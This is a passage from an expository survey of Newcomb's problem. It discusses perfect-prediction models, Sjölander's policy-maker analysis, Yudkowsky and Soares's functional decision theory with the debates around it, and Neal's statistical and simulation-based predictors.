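*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* extends the idea to players who choose at the same time. Consider a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual betrayal gives each 1, and a lone betrayer gets 3 while the victim gets 0. Each player can guarantee at least 1 by betraying, which removes both outcomes in which someone gets 0. With only the two matching outcomes left, each player can guarantee 2 by cooperating, which removes mutual betrayal. In games of this type, at most one outcome survives, and sometimes none does.

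Mary's position is harder to defend than a one-boxer's. She already has the loaf when she decides whether to pay, so she is like the chooser who sees the $1,000,000 through the window. EDT and CDT agree that such a chooser should take everything. Mary pays only because she reasons that if she were going to leave without paying, Peter would not have given her the loaf. Fourny compares this to following a Kantian moral rule, and grants that the players need only believe in perfect prediction, whether or not it exists. But if Mary stops believing in it, she has no reason to pay, and Peter loses a loaf. The theorems show what people should do if they assume perfect prediction, but don't give anyone a reason to assume it.

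### Intervening on the decision theory

Sjölander's model of June 2026 keeps the intervention but applies it to the decision theory the agent follows instead of to her act. The theory influences her act and may also influence the forecast, because her way of reasoning could show in her eye movements, body language or brain activity, and the predictor may pick up these signs.

Sjölander then compares theories from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one of them, for instance through education. Average winnings would be:

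$1,000 × P(two-boxing) + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing))

Everybody who follows CDT takes both boxes. So does everybody who follows Sjölander's own proposal, *personal decision theory*, which tells an agent to maximise what she expects an act to bring to her in particular and not to the average member of the population. Everybody who follows EDT takes one box, provided the predictor is good enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if the policy-maker enforces CDT instead of EDT. Then:

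average under CDT − average under EDT = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ

CDT does better only if Δ is below 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001. If the switch changes even one in 500 of the predictor's forecasts, EDT does better.

Two invented predictors show that Δ can differ greatly when R does not. The first looks only at family records. Half the population comes from families whose children grow up to follow EDT nine times in ten, and the other half from families whose children follow CDT nine times in ten, and the predictor forecasts accordingly. The second scans brains and identifies the theory in use nine times in ten. In the population as it stands, both have R = 0.9. They come apart when the policy-maker steps in:

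| Predictor's method | Average under EDT | Average under CDT | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Family records** | $500,000 | $501,000 | 0 |
| **Brain scans** | $900,000 | $101,000 | 0.8 |

The policy-maker cannot change anybody's family, so the first predictor makes the same forecasts as before, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The second predictor detects the new theory and changes its forecasts accordingly. The results under the two predictors are the same four sums that intervening and conditioning on the act gave for the 1,000 players, but here the choice between intervening and conditioning depends on how the predictor works.

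Sjölander proves that CDT beats EDT on the policy-maker's test, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any rival, if agents have correct beliefs and a theory affects their winnings only through what they do. Newcomb's problem is unusual because the theory also influences the forecast, which breaks the second condition.

A theory that sometimes randomises can do better than either. Suppose that if someone two-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². The best p is then 0.0005, or taking both boxes once in 2,000 games, which earns an average of 25 cents more per game than always one-boxing.

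MacDermott and colleagues take a similar approach, but within the agent's own reasoning. Their agent asks what would follow from setting her decision *rule*, and since the predictor's forecast depends on the rule, she takes one box. The predictor has already examined that rule, and whether she can still think of herself as setting it depends on whether the link between rule and forecast is physical or, as some one-boxers hold, logical.

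Free choice and skilled prediction can fit in one model if what is freely chosen is the decision theory rather than the act. The policy-maker sets the theory from outside the model, the brain scanner reads it, and the predictions are still right nine times in ten, without any influence running backwards in time. Two-boxers can accept all of this, since Mackie gave the same advice to a player who hears of the game early enough to shape her character.

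However, the critics' objection can arise again, as the family-records predictor shows. It was right 90% of the time before the policy-maker intervened but only half the time afterwards, because the intervention cut the link between family and theory. Preserving its accuracy would require intervening on the families. If a predictor used still earlier causes, the intervention would have to happen before the chooser was born.

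Sjölander's test also ranks theories for someone who acts before the predictor does, whereas the person in front of the boxes chooses afterward. If the predictor filled the opaque box because she was trained in EDT, she can agree that this was the best training to have had and still ask whether she should now leave the $1,000 behind.

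## Yudkowsky's Omega and the agent as a computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the chooser should leave the $1,000 behind even though the predictor has already filled the boxes. He argued for this in a 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and later developed a decision theory to support it. On his view, the chooser decides by carrying out a computation whose result the predictor has already worked out, so she can be perfectly predictable and still be the one who decides.

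### Omega

In the post, a superintelligence called Omega comes to Earth from another galaxy, picks a human, sets down the two boxes and flies away. People have watched it play 100 times. Everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, and everyone who took only the opaque box got $1,000,000. *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on the website Arbital, gives a version in which Omega has been right all 67 times and may also be able to foresee a coin flip.

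| | Nozick's predictor | Omega | Effect on the chooser's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence of skill** | Correct forecasts about her and about many similar people | Correct forecasts about other people only | She has to infer that she is predictable from the fact that they were |
| **After filling the boxes** | Nozick does not say where it goes | It leaves for its next game | She has nobody to persuade, trick or defy |
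| **Coin tosses** | It leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to toss a coin | It foresees the toss | She cannot escape the forecast by using a coin, but she pays no penalty for how she decides |
| **The clear box, if she leaves it** | Nozick does not say | It vanishes in a puff of smoke | None, though she cannot leave the $1,000 for somebody else |

Like the record of Nozick's predictor, Omega's record leaves room for error, so the story does not contradict itself. The new treatment of coin tosses matters more to Yudkowsky's argument, which requires Omega to care only about what people will do, not how they decide.

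The Arbital page lists "I have free will, so Omega can't predict me" among people's first reactions. It also notes that people often have strong opinions about the problem, which makes accurate forecasts more realistic. Someone who has thought hard about the problem and is sure that one-boxing is right is easier to predict than someone who keeps wavering, but hardly less free.

### Envying another person's choice

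Yudkowsky's main demand in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* is that "Rational agents should WIN". His one-boxer asks the two-boxer, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The two-boxer answers that Omega has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about that.

The post quotes a fuller version of this reply from a 1999 book by Joyce, in which Rachel takes the extra money and Irene refuses it. Rachel says the reason she isn't rich is that she isn't the kind of person the predictor expects to refuse. When Irene asks whether she wishes she were, Rachel admits that she does, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. With the sums used here, Irene's options were $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, while Rachel's were nothing or $1,000. With Irene's options, Rachel would have taken the $1,001,000.

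Yudkowsky replies that a rational person may envy someone's genes or happy temperament, but never their choice, because she could make the same choice herself. Omega rewards everyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. It could instead have rewarded a particular gene, or only people who chose an option by listing them all in English and picking the last one alphabetically. Yudkowsky also finds it odd that a two-boxer might gladly spend an extra hour looking for an argument that would convince her to one-box. People normally think to find out which choice is best, not to find reasons for a choice they already wish were best.

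Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. They accept that no theory does best in every unfair problem, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to exactly the people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. But they consider Newcomb's problem fair, because its predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers".

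Rachel can answer that Omega pays people based on what it predicts they will do, not on what they actually do. Irene would still have received the million if she had unexpectedly taken both boxes, and Rachel would have left with nothing if she had unexpectedly taken only one. Omega therefore rewards a disposition, and the act is only a sign of which disposition a person had.

This answer treats Rachel's disposition as part of her circumstances, like a gene, and her choice as something separate that comes later. But her disposition to take both boxes may be her way of reasoning about them, and her choice the conclusion of that reasoning. If so, she cannot envy the disposition to take one box without also envying the choice to do so. The argument from regret therefore cannot settle the matter without an account of what a choice is.

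The two sides do agree about precommitment, which means binding oneself to an act in advance. A follower of CDT who hears about the game before Omega examines her should bind herself to one-boxing, since that causes Omega to fill the box. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses this agreement to answer Nozick, who asked one-boxers how the boxes differ from cases of inherited disease. The cases differ even by the standards of CDT, because binding oneself to one-boxing gets the box filled, while binding oneself to avoid an act that a harmful gene encourages does not remove the gene. However, this difference concerns what to do beforehand, and a two-boxer can accept it and still think she should take both boxes once Omega has made its prediction.

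The 2008 post applies the point to artificial intelligence. A program that follows CDT, can rewrite its own code and expects to meet Omega will rewrite itself to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory of rational choice would not advise people to stop following it. Burgess and Joyce accept that CDT gives this advice but do not consider it a defect. Their position is reasonable, because a disposition can be beneficial even when acting on it is not. A shopkeeper may profit from a reputation for never giving discounts and still lose money on a particular day by refusing one.

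### Two calculators

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 83 when somebody enters 71 + 12. Neither influences the other, but anyone who sees one screen knows what is on the other. They agree because they are doing the same sum, and they would still agree if different companies had designed them.

Yudkowsky uses a harder calculation to show how unusual this connection is. Suppose someone has heard that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, compute the product, and she thinks each has a 50% chance of showing 669,186. If the results were independent, the chance of both showing it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the chance is about 0.5, and she would be foolish to bet that the calculators will disagree.

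An ordinary common cause does not fully explain this. If she knew everything relevant about how two dice had left the hand, seeing how one landed would tell her nothing more about the other. But she could inspect every circuit in both calculators and, unless she also did the multiplication, she would still learn what was on one screen by looking at the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds the result of the calculation to the causal diagram:

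screen in Mongolia ← result of 678 × 987 → screen on Neptune

The extra item in the diagram represents a person's uncertainty about arithmetic, which behaves much like uncertainty about a cause. Yudkowsky does not mean that numbers physically affect electronic circuits.

He treats a decision in the same way. A chooser's beliefs and wishes go in, she deliberates, and an act comes out. Omega works out the result beforehand. It need not repeat every step, just as the young Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have found that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. Omega's answer matches hers because both answer the same question. Omega doesn't force her choice, just as the calculator in Mongolia doesn't force the one on Neptune to give the same answer.

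In Yudkowsky's view, a person is part of the physical world, and her deliberation is one of the physical processes that produce her act. He thinks that people see a threat to freedom here because they imagine the agent and physics as rivals, so that if physics fixes the decision, the agent seems to have nothing to contribute. He compares the person to an aeroplane, which consists entirely of atoms. Engineers describe its flight by the laws of aerodynamics, which do not compete with the laws governing the atoms. He also argues that if physics did not determine an act, human choice could not determine it either.

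He contrasts this with a world in which an alien author has written history in advance and hidden machines keep events on course. If a dictator in that world refused to start the war in the script, the machines would change his mind or find somebody else to start it, so decisions there would not affect the outcome. In a deterministic world without such machines, events depend on what people decide, even though their decisions have causes. Yudkowsky adds that yesterday's choices are as fixed as anything can be, yet nobody concludes that they were not choices.

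This compatibilist view defends freedom as control by the agent's own deliberation. It doesn't show that the agent could have acted otherwise given the same past. The comparison with calculators doesn't establish even control, because a calculator, unlike a chooser, cannot care which answer it shows. The chooser might have taken both boxes if she had found the dominance argument more convincing, and this responsiveness to reasons makes the choice hers. The computational picture adds an explanation of how a forecast can match her choice without influencing it.

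### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky turned the picture into a rule that he called timeless decision theory. Its successor, which he published with Soares, is functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows either theory chooses as if she were setting the result of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Writing do(…) for an intervention, the difference from CDT is:

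CDT: choose the *a* with the highest expected payoff given do(my act = *a*)

FDT: choose the *a* with the highest expected payoff given do(the output of this procedure = *a*)

The rule needs an account of what changes along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the term "subjunctive dependence" for this. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. For example, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are given the same sum, their answers both depend on the function they compute. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such shared dependence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

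For Newcomb's problem the diagram is:

forecast ← output of the decision procedure → act

At R = 0.99 the agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose this procedure returns "one box". Then she takes one box, and the predictor very probably foresaw it. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the result is worth $990,000.
2. Suppose it returns "two boxes". Then the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and the result is worth $11,000.
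3. The procedure therefore returns "one box".

Intervening on the computation, unlike intervening on the act, does not reduce the predictor's accuracy. The forecast and the act both depend on the computation, so when the agent sets it, they change together and R stays at 0.99.

EDT gives the same figures for the boxes as FDT, but the two theories differ about the smoking lesion. Whether an agent has the lesion does not depend on what her decision procedure returns, so an FDT agent gives cancer the same probability whether she imagines smoking or abstaining, and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a major advantage of FDT that it recommends both one-boxing and smoking, though they also think the lesion story is badly confused. If everyone followed EDT and avoided smoking, smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion, and the statistics that led them to abstain would be false.

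FDT's advice therefore depends on how the predictor works as well as on how often it is right. A predictor that consults only family records may have R = 0.9, but it filled the box without working out anything about how this chooser reasons. An agent who follows FDT should treat that predictor like the lesion and take both boxes. She therefore needs to know how the predictor works, which the standard story leaves out, although Omega's origins and record suggest that it understands how people reason.

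FDT departs furthest from the other theories when the chooser can see into the opaque box. Suppose the predictor fills it if and only if it expects her to take that box alone on seeing it full. She looks, and the money is there. CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because she evaluates what her procedure returns for someone who sees a full box:

| Output on seeing a full box | What probably happens | Expected payoff |
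|---|---|---|
| **"One box"** | She sees a full box and takes it alone | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| **"Two boxes"** | She sees an empty box and takes both | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |

These calculations assume that she takes both boxes if she finds the opaque one empty. When she imagines taking both now, she imagines that she would probably never have seen the money in front of her.

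Yudkowsky and Soares defend this advice by comparing it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to town only if she is going to pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so under both CDT and EDT she should keep the money. If she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. Yudkowsky and Soares think that her situation in town is equivalent to facing a transparent box that is full, and they find it inconsistent to pay the driver but take both boxes. They concede that the driver's case has moral overtones, which may explain why people judge the two cases differently.

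*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical reply, argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. That seems right for someone who can already see the money. She can agree that people like her seldom see a full box, but she is looking at one and has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. The argument from regret also has little force against her, because she will leave with more money than Irene.

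### Supposing that the computation returned something else

A follower of FDT compares what would happen if her procedure returned "one box" with what would happen if it returned "two boxes". But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output, just as 71 + 12 has only one answer. If it returns "one box", her supposition that it returns "two boxes" is logically impossible. Philosophers call conditionals that start from an impossible supposition counterpossibles, and they disagree about how to evaluate them.

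Yudkowsky answers that people can reason sensibly about something impossible as long as they don't know it is impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could work out what would follow if it were false. Similarly, an agent who is still deciding does not know which output is impossible. On his account, she considers several imaginary worlds and learns only after choosing that all but one were impossible from the beginning.

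Yudkowsky thinks that CDT requires something worse, because its followers imagine a world that they can already see is impossible. In that world the same computation gives one answer when Omega works it out and another when the chooser does. Suppose a two-boxer gets $1,000 from a game with a perfect predictor, and somebody asks what would have happened if she had taken one box. Yudkowsky and Soares expect her to say that she would have got nothing, which means that a perfect predictor would have been wrong. This is a good objection if the predictor cannot err. It is weaker if the predictor is 99% accurate, because one one-boxer in 100 does get nothing.

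They develop the objection with a version of the story about Death and the two cities that adds dollar values. Death has predicted the traveller's movements perfectly, so he will be wherever she is tomorrow. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. An agent who follows FDT sees that she will die either way, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. Somebody then offers to sell her, for $1, a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of living.

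A follower of CDT declines the offer. Let q be her probability that Death will be in Damascus:

Staying: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

Fleeing: q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Tossing the coin: half of each, less $1 = $499,499

The values of staying and fleeing always add up to $999,000, so the better of the two is worth at least $499,500. By her calculation the coin is never worth its price, and she refuses it although she knows that Death will find her without it. Her refusal is strong evidence that something is wrong with CDT as a general theory. It is weaker evidence against two-boxing, because a two-boxer can rely on the dominance principle alone, and no dominance argument recommends refusing the coin.

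Yudkowsky also argues that only a timeless agent's suppositions about the other option can pass the ordinary test of trying it. If she two-boxes once out of curiosity, she expects to find $1,000 and probably will. If a follower of CDT one-boxes once, she will probably find $1 million, which she did not expect. But he imagines the CDT follower proposing another test, in which a force unknown to Omega presses the button for her. If Omega expected two-boxing and the force pressed "one box", she would get nothing, as CDT implies. Each theory passes its own test, but in Yudkowsky's test the agent makes the choice herself and Omega foresees it, while in the other she does not choose.

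FDT runs into trouble if the agent can prove in advance what she will do, since the impossibility of the alternative is then in plain view. Yudkowsky points out that anything follows from a contradiction. In standard logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" also counts as true whenever A is false. Imagine a program that can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill and decides by proving statements about the results:

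1. It proves that it will take the $1.
2. "If I take the $100, I get nothing" now counts as true, because the program will not take the $100.
3. A dollar is better than nothing, so it takes the $1.
4. Its proof in step 1 was therefore correct.

Every step is true, but the program has still made a terrible choice. It could have proved "if I take the $100, I get a million" just as easily. The mistake is to treat this kind of "if" as a guide to what an act would cause.

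Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem for EDT. If an agent choosing between $1 and $100 is certain that she will take the $1, she has no probabilities conditional on taking the $100, so she cannot compare the two. A little uncertainty may not help. Suppose she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes her brain, and then needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Taking the $100 looks like a loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and it remains true that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes.

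FDT avoids this trap by having the agent ignore both the evidence and the proof and use a diagram of what depends on her output. But nobody has a general method for drawing that diagram from observation, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They considered having the agent ask which *other* procedure would be best, much as Sjölander's policy-maker does. This did not help, because the predictor has forecast the procedure making the comparison, so the agent would still have to suppose that this procedure returned something else.

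They add that CDT has a similar difficulty. In a deterministic world a person can perform only one act, yet CDT requires imagining that she performs others. They conclude that a principled objection to "controlling" an output would apply equally to "controlling" an act. But FDT requires a stranger supposition than CDT does, because a different output from the same function and inputs is as impossible as 71 + 12 equalling 84. A different act would require a different past or a break in the laws of nature, and people can describe either without contradiction.

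### Whether the theory smuggles in precommitment

In November 2025, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued about whether any of this leaves the chooser a choice. The discussion began with the claim that a person is not free in choosing an act if somebody can predict it better than chance no matter how hard she tries to be unpredictable. On this view, if Omega can predict her choice in this way, asking what she should choose makes no more sense than asking what a wired circuit should output. If Omega cannot, she is free and should take both boxes.

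This test of freedom is better than predictability alone. Someone who correctly predicts that a friend will get out of bed tomorrow hasn't shown that she is unfree, because she wasn't trying to prove him wrong. But suppose he bets her $100,000 that he can predict, with more than 75% accuracy, which side of the bed she will get out of each day for a month. According to the argument, if he wins, she was not choosing her side freely.

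The conclusion doesn't follow. The bet shows that she is bad at being unpredictable, as Leslie was when he tried to choose at random. If somebody offered her $100,000 to get out on the left every morning, she would easily do it, so she controls which side she uses. Omega's record doesn't meet the test anyway, because most of the people it predicted were trying to get money, not to make its predictions fail, and one-boxers hope it has predicted them correctly.

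Defenders of Yudkowsky's view replied with the calculator analogy. An algorithm's result may be fixed, but the algorithm still has to produce it, and until then the person deciding does not know it. If someone told her the result, she could do the opposite. They argued that even a perfect predictor's knowledge therefore depends on what she decides.

The contributor who had started the discussion answered that this replaces the question of what to do now with the question of what kind of algorithm to be. Nobody denies that it is better to have been a one-boxing algorithm when Omega looked. But a person who was not one can become one only by committing herself beforehand, and the problem gives her no chance to do that. On this view, one-boxers who argue as Yudkowsky does tacitly assume precommitment. The reply was that she already is an algorithm, rather than someone who picks one, and that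 this algorithm determines her act.

That reply answers the charge. Suppose a woman who has never heard of Newcomb's problem works through the argument for FDT in front of the boxes and finds it convincing. If Omega is as good as its record suggests, it foresaw that she would be convinced and filled the box. She did not need to commit herself beforehand, or even to have an opinion. But she did not put the money there by becoming convinced, and a two-boxer will still say that she could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. To deny this, a follower of FDT has to say that if she had decided otherwise, the forecast would have been different. Horgan could not persuade two-boxers to accept this backtracking reading.

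The two sides also meant different things by "choice." The critic thought a choice requires more than one option to be open until the moment of decision, while the defenders thought it requires only that the person's own reasoning settle what she does. Calling her a computation does not show which meaning is right.

A later post on the forum tries to end the dispute about infallible predictors by placing the decision before the predictor's scan. It starts with a different game, in which the player submits a computer program that will choose for her, and a skilled programmer reads the code and fills the boxes accordingly. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that she should submit a program that takes one box, and neither side thinks the program has a decision to make when it runs. The post argues that a person is in the program's position once Omega has scanned her and her act is certain. On this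 view, she made her real decision the last time she thought about such problems before the scan, and she only carries it out in front of the boxes.

The post tests this idea with a case in which Omega has scanned the chooser but not her friends, and has not allowed for their influence. She promises to do whatever they tell her. One friend is normally a one-boxer and the other a two-boxer, but both now advise her to take both boxes, because Omega did not take their decision into account in its forecast.

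The friends' advice is sound, but the general rule is too broad. If nobody decides anything once her act is certain, then nobody in a deterministic world ever decides anything, because every act was certain before the person was born. The comparison with the program also leaves out the thinking a person does after the scan, which Omega had to foresee to predict her choice. According to the post, even a general belief, such as that being rational means winning, can count as the earlier decision. But someone who holds that belief and has never heard of the boxes still has to work out what it implies about them, and she does that only after Omega has gone.

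## Predictors that could be built from statistics or simulation

The story about Omega leaves out how it makes its forecasts, although FDT's advice depends on the method. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks that 57 years of debate have failed to settle the problem because people have not discussed it concretely. His paper of August 2026 describes a predictor that somebody could build today from statistics about groups of people, and an imaginary one that simulates the chooser's thoughts. He would take both boxes if the forecast came from statistics and usually only one if it came from a simulation. He argues that CDT gives the right answer in both cases.

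### Forecasting from categories

A statistical predictor sorts people by easily discovered facts, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. The predictor then bases its prediction for each person on how often people in the same category have taken one box. This should work better than chance because groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything, and it would be a coincidence if they did not also differ in how often they take one box.

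In one of Neal's examples there are only two categories. For 1,000 players, his percentages give these numbers:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| **Group B** | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The predictor could forecast two-boxing for everyone in group A and one-boxing for everyone in group B. It would then be right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (0.733) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (0.894). Newcomb's problem requires the same accuracy for both, so the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9% of group A. This raises its accuracy for one-boxers and lowers it for two-boxers until both are 0.770. The total number of correct forecasts falls from 870 to 770, fewer than the 850 it would get by forecasting two-boxing for everyone. But R is 0.77 for each choice, well above 0.5005, so EDT recommends one-boxing, while CDT still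 recommends two-boxing.

Collecting the statistics would take some deceit, because people may not do with real money what they say they would do. The predictor therefore has to start with sham games, telling players that its accuracy is, say, 0.7 and bribing witnesses to confirm this. It watches what they choose and works out how accurate it could have been. If the answer is below 0.7, it tries a lower figure on new players, until it can achieve the accuracy it announces. From then on it can tell players the truth. Neal doubts that anyone will ever go to this expense, but the scheme needs no new technology, and he offers it as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge.

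In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had studied their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice between one box and two. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took one box. A simple rule applied afterwards to the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time for both choices, though this figure is probably too high because Shafir and Tversky fitted the rule to the same 40 people. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post, argues that people face Newcomb's problem if they believe their choice has been predicted, as these participants did. Neal is stricter, noting that they were playing for about a dollar, had little time to think and had no good evidence for what they believed.

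### Time to think and freedom to reconsider

Neal requires that the chooser have ample time to think *after* the predictor has filled the boxes. If she finished thinking beforehand, her thinking might influence the prediction, and CDT could then recommend one-boxing too.

This rules out Slezak's proposal to use brain signals, which he returned to in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013). The signals would leave less than half a second between the forecast and the choice. Neal calls this ridiculous, since nobody can go through the argument for two-boxing in that time, let alone change her mind because of it. Schmidt's dwarfs allow the player a minute. Neal remarks that if Schmidt's argument needs such a short limit, his paper refutes itself, because it clearly took longer than a minute to write.

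The chooser must also be free, in the everyday sense, to change her mind. Spohn argued in 2011 that even someone who first hears of the problem after the forecast only discovers a view she already held. Neal replies that people sometimes reconsider a view and end up with a quite different one. His statistical predictor can allow for this because it needs to be right about most members of a group, not about each person's train of thought.

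This predictor poses little threat to anyone's freedom. One in 20 members of group A takes one box, and the statistics give no reason to think that the others could not have done the same. For some members, the forecast comes from a lottery that has nothing to do with them. The philosopher John Pollock worried in 2010 about a predictor that uses a property which fully determines people's choices. He said that having this property "may force you to take one box rather than two". Neal answers that such a choice would be involuntary whether or not a predictor used the property. If he is right, forecasting a choice adds nothing to any threat that its causes pose to freedom.

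### What the chooser must not know about herself

The hardest condition to meet is that nothing the chooser knows about herself should change her estimate of R. In the example with two groups, it matters whether she knows which group she is in:

| What she knows | P(full), one-boxing | P(full), two-boxing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the predictor works, but not her group** | 0.77 | 0.23 | One-boxing |
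| **How it works, and that she is in group A** | 0.139 | 0.139 | Two-boxing |
| **How it works, and that she is in group B** | 1 | 1 | Two-boxing |

Once a player knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she learns nothing more from her own choice about what is in the opaque box. To set a genuine Newcomb problem, a predictor should therefore use categories that people cannot place themselves in, such as those based on brain volume or a gene variant, or keep its categories secret.

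Viger and colleagues describe a philosophy student on a game show who also knows too much. From her friends' scorn for one-boxing, she can guess what the oracle expected of philosophy students. If she takes one box, the forecast is almost certain to be wrong, even though the oracle is right 99% of the time. Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and that her friends keep quiet. She may then take her own choice as a sign of what philosophy students do, and so of what the oracle expected. But if she thinks her old career makes her unusual, she again can't rely on the 99% figure in her own case, because an oracle could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still be unable to predict what a former intelligence officer would do.

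Neal calculates how much such knowledge matters when the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7. Someone who knows her group, but has no idea how people in either group choose, should still expect the predictor to be right about her with probability 0.7 if the groups are equal in size. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the probability is about 0.72 for a member of the larger group and 0.63 for a member of the smaller one. A private trait that the predictor ignores can matter more, lowering her estimate to 0.56 if only one player in five shares it.

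These figures are all above 0.5005, so EDT still recommends one-boxing, although the problem no longer fits the condition exactly. Real people know many things about themselves, including how their deliberation is going. A person who thinks of an argument for two-boxing that seems new and clever may doubt that statistics about her group could have allowed for it. Neal accepts that only experience could show whether a real predictor would meet the condition, but his argument requires only that people can easily imagine one that does.

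### Why he would take both boxes

In the example with two groups, one-boxers win much more on average than two-boxers. Within each group, however, the two-boxers do better:

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| **Group B** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **All players** | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are richer overall because 110 of the 150 are in group B, where every opaque box is full. Taking one box costs a player $1,000 in either group and does not move anyone from group A to group B.

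Each group resembles what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. Suppose a woman from Toronto knows that 80% of the city's adults make the same choice, but not which one. The predictor fills everybody's opaque box if the majority are one-boxers and nobody's if they are two-boxers. If she thinks she is typical, and at first considers either majority equally likely, then whichever choice she makes, the probability that the majority made the same one is 0.8. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Yet either every opaque box in the city is full or none is, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual argument that one-boxers end up richer does not apply.

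A one-boxer can answer that the chooser does not know which group she belongs to. Her best information is that, among people who know as little as she does, those who take one box win $770,000 on average. The two-boxer replies that the chooser would want both boxes whether she learned that she was in group A or in group B, so she should want both now. Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, rejects this step. Neal reports that, according to Ahmed, learning her group changes the problem, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only until she learns her group. To assume that this change makes no difference would be to assume that EDT is wrong.

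Neal supports this point with a test, adapted from Pollock, that reveals the hidden cause of the prediction and therefore what is in the box. After the predictor has filled the boxes, a chooser happens to get the chance to take this test for $500. She will take both boxes whatever the result, so paying for the test seems like a waste of money. Neal thinks EDT would recommend paying in a similar case about smoking, and calls this clearly irrational.

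Whether a follower of EDT would pay for the test in Newcomb's problem depends on how strongly paying indicates that the box is full. At R = 0.8, one-boxing without the test is worth $800,000 to her. If paying is as good a sign of a full box as one-boxing is, then paying and taking both boxes is worth $800,000 + $1,000 − $500 = $800,500, so she pays. If paying is no sign either way, and she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, then paying and taking both is worth only $500,500. She would then refuse even a free test, since she would expect to get only $501,000 if she took it. Avoiding free information about the box seems at least as odd as buying information that won't change what she does.

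The case for two-boxing is therefore strong when the forecast comes from statistics. FDT probably recommends two-boxing here too, as it does when the predictor consults family records. Neal points out that supporters of FDT, who like to ask followers of CDT why they aren't rich, would then face the same question.

Neal's example may still not persuade people whose reason for one-boxing is that the forecast is almost certain to be right. Nozick presumed in 1969 that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6. Followers of EDT cannot object to the example on this ground, because their theory recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 0.5005. But Fischer, who one-boxes only when error is impossible, can accept everything Neal says about groups A and B.

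### A predictor that copies the chooser

A predictor could improve its accuracy by using more facts about each person, but with enough detail there would be no similar people to compare her with. Neal argues that to reach an accuracy of 0.9999, the predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain and simulate her thoughts. It would also have to simulate the room, because her choice might depend on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Neal suspects that a close copy is possible in principle, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently from the original.

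He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of the chooser would then be conscious. It would have her memories and feel as if it were sitting in front of two boxes, so she could not tell whether she was the original or the copy. The original chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes, but the copy chooses before then, and its choice determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box.

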